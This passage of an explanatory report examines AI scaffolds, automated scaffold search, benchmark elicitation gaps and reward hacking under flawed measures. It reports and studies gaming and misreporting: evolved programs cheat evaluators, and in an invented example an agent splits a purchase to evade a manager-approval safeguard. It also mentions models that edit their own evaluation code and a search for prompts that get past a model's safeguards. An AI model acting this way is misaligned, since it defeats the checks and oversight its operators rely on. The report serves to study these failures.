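Each candidate scaffold is a Python program that controls what the model stores, retrieves and sees. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, writes the candidates. After testing each one, the loop saves the candidate's code, its scores and a full record of the model's calls. Testing one candidate can generate up to 10 million tokens of records. The agent can search all these files before writing the next candidate. A typical run tests about 60 candidates in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

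Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the search on a set of text classification tasks and found that the full records mattered. When the agent saw only earlier code and scores, the median scaffold it wrote got 34.6 per cent right. Adding summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9 per cent, but with the full records it rose to 50.0 per cent. Ishibashi and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from giving agents a database of past attempts at the circle puzzle. The results may differ because a packing program's code and score already show most of what went wrong, while a scaffold may fail because of one bad choice many steps earlier.

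On separate test data, the selected scaffold scored 48.6 per cent, compared with 40.9 for the best scaffold designed by hand, and used less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from one of the three datasets, on predicting criminal charges. On a chemistry dataset, the selected scaffold did slightly worse than the hand-designed one. On nine datasets that the search had never used, the selected scaffold had the highest average, at 73.1 per cent compared with 70.2.

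In mathematics, the search produced a scaffold that looks up solved problems similar to the current one. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, it raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points compared with no lookup. An ordinary keyword search gave most of this gain, and the evolved scaffold beat it by only 1.3 points.

The evidence is weakest for coding agents. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the evolved scaffold scored 76.4 per cent with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7 for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds that the search started from. The difference amounts to one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They looked for signs that the scaffold had memorised particular tasks, but measuring how well it generalises would require new ones.

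A group developing a competing method has since tested Meta-Harness on two other models. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta-Harness with Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and benchmark | Terminus 2 | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench-2 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.6 | 59.2 |
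| GLM-4.7-Flash, TerminalBench-2 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 45.2 | 49.6 |

Meta-Harness won two comparisons and lost two. Automated search can find useful scaffolds, but their advantage does not reliably carry over to other models and tasks.

### How close is this to self-improvement?

A system improves itself in a strong sense if each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. Most of the systems here do something more limited. Meta-Harness uses a strong model to write scaffolds, often for weaker models, and the scaffold it finds does not replace the one that runs the search. EvoX improves its own search strategy, but it cannot change the rules it uses to evaluate strategies. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer, because they improve the same code that makes the improvements. But with fixed weights, even these systems can gain only what a better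 scaffold can get out of the same model.

The model still limits what the search can find. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only in early 2026, after coding agents improved greatly, and they expect it to work better as agents improve further. Progress in scaffold search therefore depends partly on progress in training. *AutoDesign* (2026), which searches for scaffolds that turn source material into finished designs, also keeps the model's parameters fixed.

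Other work has begun to relax these limits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that edits its scaffold and solves tasks with it, so the weights and the scaffold change together. The model performed about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification without a separate, stronger model to write the scaffolds. The paper also lets the model repair evaluation code, which could fix faulty tests but also gives the model some control over how its success is judged.

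The improvements a loop finds can also help build later models, though this is slower. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the Gemini models it runs on, and Google now regularly uses it in designing its AI chips. Each cycle requires a new training run or a new generation of chips, and people decide what to optimise and whether to adopt the result. Faster training doesn't necessarily make the next model better at finding further savings. Testing whether it does would mean giving successive models the same search problem and budget, and measuring whether each finds larger improvements than the last.

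## How much does the scaffold matter when the model stays the same?

To measure what a scaffold adds, researchers must change the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Leaderboards rarely allow this comparison. An entry usually names only the model, although the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If one company reports 60 per cent with its own scaffold and a rival reports 55 per cent with a different one, the five-point gap may come from the models, the scaffolds, or how well each model suits its scaffold.

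Changing the scaffold can change a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored highest, rose from 45.9 to 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* and accept only two ways of comparing models on long tasks. One is to run every model in the same scaffold, which ranks the models fairly for that scaffold but perhaps not for others. The other is to run every combination of several models and several scaffolds.

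Testing every model with every scaffold is the only way to reveal interactions between them. If a new scaffold raises one model's score by 20 points and another's by 1, its effect depends on the model, and the average gain of 10.5 points describes neither model.

### Three scaffolds and five models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions in advance and tested five models in each of three scaffolds. GAIA is a collection of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 139 of them, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next. Each model attempted every question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

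The first scaffold was the standard ReAct loop. In the second, planner-actor-rater, one call split up the task, another carried out the parts with tools, and the last reviewed progress and could ask for revisions. In the third, plan-then-execute, the model wrote a plan without tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, in percentage points.

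| Model | Failed runs counted as wrong | Runs hit by a software fault excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, between Opus with planner-actor-rater at 84 per cent and Opus with ReAct at 56 per cent, but its size depends on how failed runs are counted. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not read, which stopped the run. On the harder questions, about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds failed to finish, nearly all for this reason. Counting those runs as wrong penalises the scaffolds for a fault in other software. Excluding them assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. That may be too generous, because the fault arose when the model fetched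 web pages, and questions that require this may be harder. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and an editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore can't separate the effect of the loop's structure from the effect of the tools. This is a serious problem for the headline result. In Starace's statistical model, the two planning scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount relative to ReAct, so most of the 28-point difference is between scaffolds whose tools differed too.

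The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is the cleaner test of structure. On the harder questions, Gemini got 86.0 per cent right with plan-then-execute and 75.2 per cent with planner-actor-rater, though the margins of error overlap. The evidence from Haiku is firmer, because on the easier questions it got only 22.6 per cent right with plan-then-execute, clearly below its score with either of the other scaffolds. Structure alone can therefore matter a good deal, but its effect depends on the model, since plan-then-execute worked best for Gemini and poorly for Haiku.

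Starace had planned to switch on the models' written reasoning but left it off because its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do much of what a separate planning call does, so the planning scaffolds might help less with reasoning on, but the experiment didn't test this.

Making more tool calls did not lead to better results. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for plan-then-execute. When a tool call failed partway through, ReAct still reached a right answer 38 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for planner-actor-rater and 51 per cent for plan-then-execute. The rater may catch errors, or a written plan may still be usable after a step fails. The browser could also explain part of the difference, since reading a page in a browser may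 take several calls where a search takes one.

### Large gaps and small ones

Other studies report effects of very different sizes, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected some of the largest. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in a scaffold built for software work and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent with the same change. When the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, kept the model the same and raised its score on command-line tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent by changing the prompt, adding checks and altering the code between the model and its tools.

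These cases prove that changing the scaffold can have a large effect, but not how often it does. Several come from companies describing improvements to their own agents, and companies have little reason to publish changes that made no difference.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way of shortening a long context. The improved one added retries and selected what to keep in the context. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

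| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Averaged across the grid of models and scaffolds, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

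That ratio depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. They picked these three because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so a small difference between models was nearly guaranteed. If a fourth model had scored 20 points below the others in every scaffold, the variance between models would have risen from about 2 to about 77, four times the variance between scaffolds. The changes in ranking are weak evidence too. GLM beat Kimi in the minimal scaffold by half a point, or one extra success in 200 runs.

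Two other studies found that the scaffold hardly mattered. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 jobs that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The jobs took human bankers five hours on average. Each piece of work was scored by the share of a detailed checklist it met. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0, 53.2 and 52.9 in three open-source scaffolds, and GPT-5.2 scored 54.5, 56.1 and 56.7. Running time varied far more than quality. GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes per task in the fastest scaffold and almost 30 in the slowest, which also gave its lowest score.

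The strongest claim that scaffolds matter little comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using three models and two scaffolds. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying an unknown compound from its spectra. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict success. The language models' reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, the task environment and its scope for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

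Here the choice of models and scaffolds worked in the opposite direction. The models were very different, with GPT-4o from 2024 alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffolds were similar: both ran a simple loop of actions and observations, and they differed mainly in how the model expressed a tool call. Two scaffolds this similar would be expected to account for only a small share, whether or not other scaffolds account for more.

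### What could reconcile the results

The two most extreme figures, 7.8 times and 1.5 per cent, do not contradict each other. Both measure the scaffold's effect relative to other sources of variation, and that variation depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks the researchers chose. An effect in percentage points for a specific change of scaffold is easier to compare across studies.

The studies also differed in what their scaffolds lacked. The three scaffolds in BankerToolBench were mature products that could all run code, edit files and call outside tools, so swapping one for another took away nothing essential. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' minimal scaffold could not retry a failed call or shorten its context, and both abilities matter in a task of up to 50 steps. The choice of scaffold should therefore make a large difference when a task needs something that one scaffold provides, another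 lacks, and the model cannot supply.

A better scaffold can stop an agent from forgetting what it has found, but it can't easily supply a skill the model lacks, such as interpreting a spectrum. Ríos-García and colleagues tested this limit by placing part of an earlier successful run in the agent's context before it started. In routine computational work, one or two good steps were enough to beat the usual score. In identifying compounds or planning a chemical synthesis, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

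The same reasoning helps explain why studies disagree about rankings. According to Starace, a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations found that changing the scaffold affected agents' scores but left their order fairly stable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found frequent reversals, but among three models with nearly equal scores. A ten-point shift can reorder models that are three points apart but not models that are thirty points apart.

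### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

Starace wrongly predicted that scaffolds would matter less as models got better, which many people also expect. On the easier questions, with the faulty runs excluded, the gap fell with ability within Anthropic's range, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable of the three depended on its scaffold as much as the least capable. The ReAct arm used different tools, which weakens this finding as it does the others, but the results don't support steady shrinkage.

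On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold appears to affect scores less in newer models. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent with a low-effort setup and 62.2 per cent with a carefully developed one, a gap of about 29 points. For the next generation, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite monitoring by the research group Epoch AI, which found gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In their own tests, the scores of three models from 2026 varied by 8.5 to 13 points. These figures are consistent with a shrinking effect but don't establish one, because each study used different scaffolds and the 34-point drops on the small version of the same benchmark also involved models of the GPT-5 generation.

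Percentage points are also a poor measure of whether a scaffold still matters. Suppose a scaffold always multiplies the odds of success by four. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time rises to 17 per cent, a gain of 12 points. One that succeeds a third of the time rises to two thirds, a gain of 33. One that succeeds 95 per cent of the time rises to 98.7, a gain of less than 4, although the scaffold has cut its failures by almost three quarters. As models improve on a fixed benchmark, the gain can grow and then shrink while the scaffold's effect on the odds stays the same, and a harder benchmark would raise it again.

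### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking recent gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced overlong histories with a summary. With these changes, the score on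 the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now tests models in both ways. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's launch-day scores, in per cent, for four of the six settings that control how much it reasons.

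| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. In the standard setup it made a large difference, and a little reasoning did worse than none. One plausible explanation is that the model in the standard setup, without its earlier reasoning, has to work out the same things again at every turn. The costs fit this explanation, since the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $17,000 with the adapter.

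Scoring 99.9 took both the adapter and a model as good as Astra. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the scaffold's role. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and chooses no moves. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of memory, and it reached only 38.3 per cent, though on a different set of games.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with the adapter. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026 in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The gap between setups was 25 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra already had almost no room to improve with the adapter, so any progress in the standard setup had to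 narrow the gap. The fall from 37 to 30 points therefore does not show that the newer model benefits less from the adapter.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because this gives every model the same minimal interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to work under those conditions. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do in a product needs the other score, since OpenAI's products preserve reasoning and summarise long histories.

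Models can also keep their memory in ordinary files. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open model with 176 billion parameters inside OpenAI's Codex scaffold on a single graphics card. The agent tested ideas about each game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that persisted across contexts. The best version scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but the test conditions differed too much to rank the two directly. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, not just to the files.

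### How training absorbs a scaffold

Developers can train a model to do on its own what a scaffold used to make it do. They let the model work on many tasks with tools, reward the runs that succeed, and adjust its weights to make the behaviour behind those runs more likely. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation, and say that training increasingly builds in behaviours such as planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors. Reasoning models are the clearest result, because they can draft, criticise and revise in one call, while an early scaffold had to request each step separately.

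Tests on small models show how much of this work a scaffold has to do when the model has not been trained to do it. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold for models that run on a laptop and compared it with three existing scaffolds on 18 tasks, each of which required a correct output file. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model size (parameters) | Mingbird | Best of the other three |
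|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.821 | 0.271 |
| 4 billion | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| 12 billion | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| 35 billion | 0.941 | 0.896 |

In the other scaffolds, 53 of the smallest model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the tasks allowed at least 90. Mingbird inspects the working folder and rejects the model's claim that the job is finished if its checks fail. On 18 further tasks, turning off most of these controls reduced the smallest model's score from 0.861 to 0.710. This model needed a program to enforce checking, since adding a sentence to the prompt that told it to check its own work did not close the gap between the scaffolds.

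The advantage was far smaller with the largest model, as we would expect if larger models check their own work more reliably. But it was larger at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, so it did not shrink steadily with size. The models also came from different families, and Wang and Huang designed both the winning scaffold and the tasks. They make no claim about scaling, and the table alone would not support one.

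Training can't replace every part of a scaffold. The model still needs outside software to run its programs, and better weights cannot recover reasoning that a scaffold has deleted. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model makes up for missing feedback. They note that Anthropic has redesigned the parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them. Their claim is right about feedback from the outside world but too strong for mistakes that a model can find by thinking longer. Vercel's two-tool agent also suggests that some parts of a scaffold do become a hindrance.

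Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. In *AGENCYBENCH*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ten long scenarios, mostly software and research work. They used their own scaffold and the agent toolkits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Average scores for four of the models are shown here in per cent.

| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
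|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Claude scored 20.5 points higher in Anthropic's toolkit than in the researchers' scaffold, but the toolkit isn't better for every model, since GPT-5.2 and Kimi scored lower in it. Li and colleagues infer that Anthropic trained Claude with its own tool definitions and prompt structure, and they suspect that the makers of GLM-4.6 tuned it for the same toolkit. They had no access to the training, and ten scenarios are too few to conclude much from GPT-5.2's 1.3-point gain in OpenAI's toolkit. Their inference is still reasonable, because other developers have trained models for the way they will be run. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summarised histories, and Frieder trained one version of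 the competition model on records of its own runs inside the scaffold it would use.

As models improve, they can depend less on the scaffold in some ways and more in others. A model that has learned to plan and check its work needs less prompting to do so, but a model that has learned to use one set of tools and one form of memory can perform much worse when an evaluator replaces them with generic ones.

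### What happens to the "bare model"

Absorption raises the baseline set by the bare model. In the repair job from the first section, one in four of the model's first attempts passed the tests, so a passing file counted for 2 bits. If further training raises that to one in two, the same file counts for only 1 bit, even though the scaffolded system is no weaker. The count falls because the measure subtracts the bare model's ability, which now includes some of the optimisation the loop used to do.

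A model trained with tools and a record of its earlier reasoning is in unfamiliar conditions without them, so removing the scaffold does not reveal the model's natural state. Its score then reflects both its ability and how well it copes with the change. "Bare model" is still a useful name for a test condition if the evaluator says what the condition includes. ARC Prize's standard setup is minimal but not bare, since it calls the model repeatedly and carries its notes forward.

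### Why a measured score is a lower bound

Evaluators who want to know what a model could do, for instance because a dangerous ability would call for safeguards, face a harder problem than ranking products. Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the score of model *M* in scaffold *H*. The evaluator wants the highest value of *B* over all scaffolds that somebody might build, but can test only a few. The elicitation gap is the difference:

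elicitation gap = max over *H* of *B*(*M*, *H*) − the score measured.

Nobody can try every scaffold, so the maximum can't be calculated. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only reflect a poor scaffold. Someone who tested GPT-6 Astra only in the standard setup would have recorded 62.7 per cent and might have concluded that the remaining games were too hard for it.

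METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds on what models can do. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did lighter work on the others. This uneven effort leaves each score valid as a lower bound but distorts comparisons between models, since the bound may be close for one model and far too low for another. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little effort and can show that a result is fragile. A result that changes little under the second scaffold could still change under a third.

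A single score can also be too high. If an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds and reports the best score, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, chance will raise the reported score by about 4.6 points on average. Testing the winner on new tasks removes that bias. Models may also have seen the answers, which are public for the GAIA questions that Starace used. An agent can also earn a high score without doing the task if its scaffold lets it find a weakness in the scoring.

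## What happens when the loop optimises a flawed measure?

Most evaluators measure a proxy for what the user wants, such as passed tests for working software or a reward model's score for human approval. A proxy can score ordinary answers accurately but badly overrate a few unusual ones. This hardly matters when a bare model answers once, because it seldom writes the overrated ones. A loop that selects for high scores will favour them, so more search can make the results worse while the score keeps rising.

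### How selection finds a rare flaw

Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and outscores every answer that doesn't. Best-of-*n* then returns an exploit whenever at least one of the *n* answers uses the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

To see what this does to quality, suppose also that the evaluator ranks honest answers perfectly, that their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the exploit is worth 0. The best of *n* honest answers has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), so the average quality of the answer returned is

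0.999ⁿ × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Attempts | Chance of returning the exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

Quality peaks at 31 attempts. Beyond about 690 attempts, the loop produces worse answers than a single attempt would, although the average score never falls. Spot checks are unlikely to give much warning, since someone who inspects 100 random answers has a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

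### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, used these to select answers, and then scored those answers with the large model.

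For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's own. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak comes at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 attempts, where *R* is 1. It falls to 0.95 at 1,000 attempts and 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

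Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the damage from over-optimisation. A larger answering model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead of selecting among its answers, needed far more divergence both to reach the same quality and to over-optimise. A safe limit in nats for one method therefore doesn't apply to the other.

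Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A decline requires errors that become more serious among the highest-scoring answers, as with the exploit in the example.

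These curves compare one learned measure with another, so the constants may differ for human judges. Later work has built on the overall shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) assumes this rise and fall and examines how far a model can safely move from its starting point when the proxy was trained on a given number of human comparisons.

### Stopping near the peak

If quality rises and then falls, one remedy is to stop searching near the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, as best-of-n makes more attempts, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

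The theorem as stated is too general. Suppose 1 per cent of answers exploit a flaw, but one answer in 100,000 is good enough to outscore the exploits without using the flaw. The quality of the selected answer then rises over the first few attempts, falls as the loop starts selecting exploits, and rises again when the loop makes hundreds of thousands of attempts. There is a single turning point in the simpler case where true quality rises and then falls as the score increases.

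HedgeTune uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate the number of attempts at which true quality peaks, then sets the number of attempts to match. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In the paper's experiments, this kind of hedging gave better true quality than ordinary best-of-n for little extra computation.

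However, someone must first obtain the true scores, and the scored answers may not include a rare exploit. If one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, a set of 500 answers will contain none 61 per cent of the time. The scores would then show only improvement, and HedgeTune would recommend more search.

### When feedback changes what the model writes

Unlike best-of-n, feedback can lead a model to write exploits it would almost never produce otherwise. Pan and colleagues (2024) call this in-context reward hacking, because text in the model's context causes it, without any change to the weights. They distinguish two routes, which two invented examples can illustrate.

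The first route is refining outputs. Suppose a charity asks a model to write subject lines for its emails and reports back how many people opened each one. The first line might be "Our spring newsletter". After several rounds it might be "There is a problem with your donation", which more people open because it alarms them. Each revision kept whatever had raised the number of opens, so the subject line became misleading even though nobody asked for that.

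The second route is refining policies, where the feedback changes how an agent acts. For example, an agent ordering laboratory supplies learns from an error message that purchases above £500 need a manager's approval. It treats this safeguard as an obstacle and splits the order into two purchases of £300, which go through without approval.

A test that collects one answer per prompt would miss both problems, because the first subject line was honest and the first order was in the open. Evaluators have to run the whole loop, with realistic errors and enough rounds for the behaviour to change.

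An experiment in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of steps can matter. Agents rewrote small programs for graphics chips, and the loop rewarded them for the speed of each program on its own. The researchers separately measured whether the new programs made training a complete model faster. The gap between success on the two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

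By the end, 74 per cent of the runs had improved the measured speed without improving the real task. This figure probably overstates exploitation, since an improvement to one small part may be too slight to speed up the whole task. The loop also selected among candidates, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of selection.

Zhao and colleagues tested self-review, in which the model periodically looked back over the run and judged whether it was exploiting the measure. On the graphics programs, reviewing after about 15 per cent of steps cut the rate of false improvements from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but reviewing after 10 or 20 per cent of steps didn't reduce it. Chance may explain part of this result, since there is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency should work. Reviewing after every new best score cut the rate to 59.1 per cent on the graphics programs,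 but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on a second set of tasks, about scheduling and packing.

Repeated sampling can find more exploits than a loop that gives the model feedback. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) turned 32 real regulations into simulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. They asked a 30-billion-parameter model for strategies that would score well, without mentioning loopholes. Repeated sampling rediscovered 53.8 per cent of the known loopholes. A loop that told the model which exploits were now forbidden found only 42.8 per cent with the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning found 61.3 per cent.

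A fixed model could therefore find most of these exploits by trying many times. It may have memorised some of them, since the loopholes are public. Here too, new rules and self-criticism often blocked only the shallowest exploits.

### Flaws that evolutionary searches exploited

Evolutionary program search combines feedback with repeated selection, so it strongly optimises for whatever the evaluator measures. Its users have documented many cases of reward hacking, in which a program scores well on the measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

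The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months and often found it optimising a flawed measure. One candidate program created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator's code, but an evaluator still has to rely on some properties of the output. One user recalled that "it was cheating" when a run seemed to be going well.

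A second agent in the interface checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. The agent caught many common ones, but candidates still exploited others. The mathematicians therefore began with short trial runs, inspected the best candidates, fixed the evaluator and started again. This works as long as somebody can recognise a bad solution, and it takes up much of an expert's time.

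An evaluator can also fail by omitting a requirement that seemed too obvious to check. As a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that discard most of this cache while harming the model's answers as little as possible.

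Two of the evolved rules were supposed to discard 88 per cent of the cache but discarded nothing. A change to one line of code had removed the instruction to keep only the most important entries, and the evaluator never counted how many remained. The two rules therefore scored 95.6 on a test of finding information in long prompts, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with the whole cache. With the line repaired, they scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best genuine rule.

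This could have happened without any intention to cheat. The model might have dropped the instruction by accident, and selection would have kept the mistake because it scored well.

In a later run of 1,500 rounds, the same fault displaced a real discovery. At round 1,073, the best program scored 90.7, almost as high as the researchers' best rule under the same conditions. By round 1,264, a program that again kept the whole cache had replaced it. The faulty line was in a part of the code that comments marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve neither told the model about the markers nor blocked edits outside them.

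Poudel and colleagues responded by checking the size of the output at every stage. A program that keeps too much now counts as invalid and gets no score, however well it does on the test. This completely closes one loophole, but it only covers a requirement that somebody has thought to write down.

Random variation can also make a measure misleading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The search tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap between the original design's test error and perfect performance. But the researchers think a large early improvement was mostly luck, because the same design performs differently each time it is trained.

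If 2,500 equally good designs were each measured once, the best-scoring one would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than average by luck alone. The researchers reduced the problem by training each design several times. Averaging four independent measurements, for example, halves the random error.

In a separate run, AlphaEvolve searched for prompts that could get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so the search moved towards inputs that stopped the system from responding. Counting a missing response as a failure fixed this. Kramár and colleagues advise starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search does not optimise, because a widening gap between those measures and the optimised one is an early sign of trouble.

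### How one exploit takes over a population

An exploit in best-of-n spoils one result, but an evolutionary search can also use the candidate containing it as a parent. The model's small changes to that candidate are then likely to leave the exploit in place.

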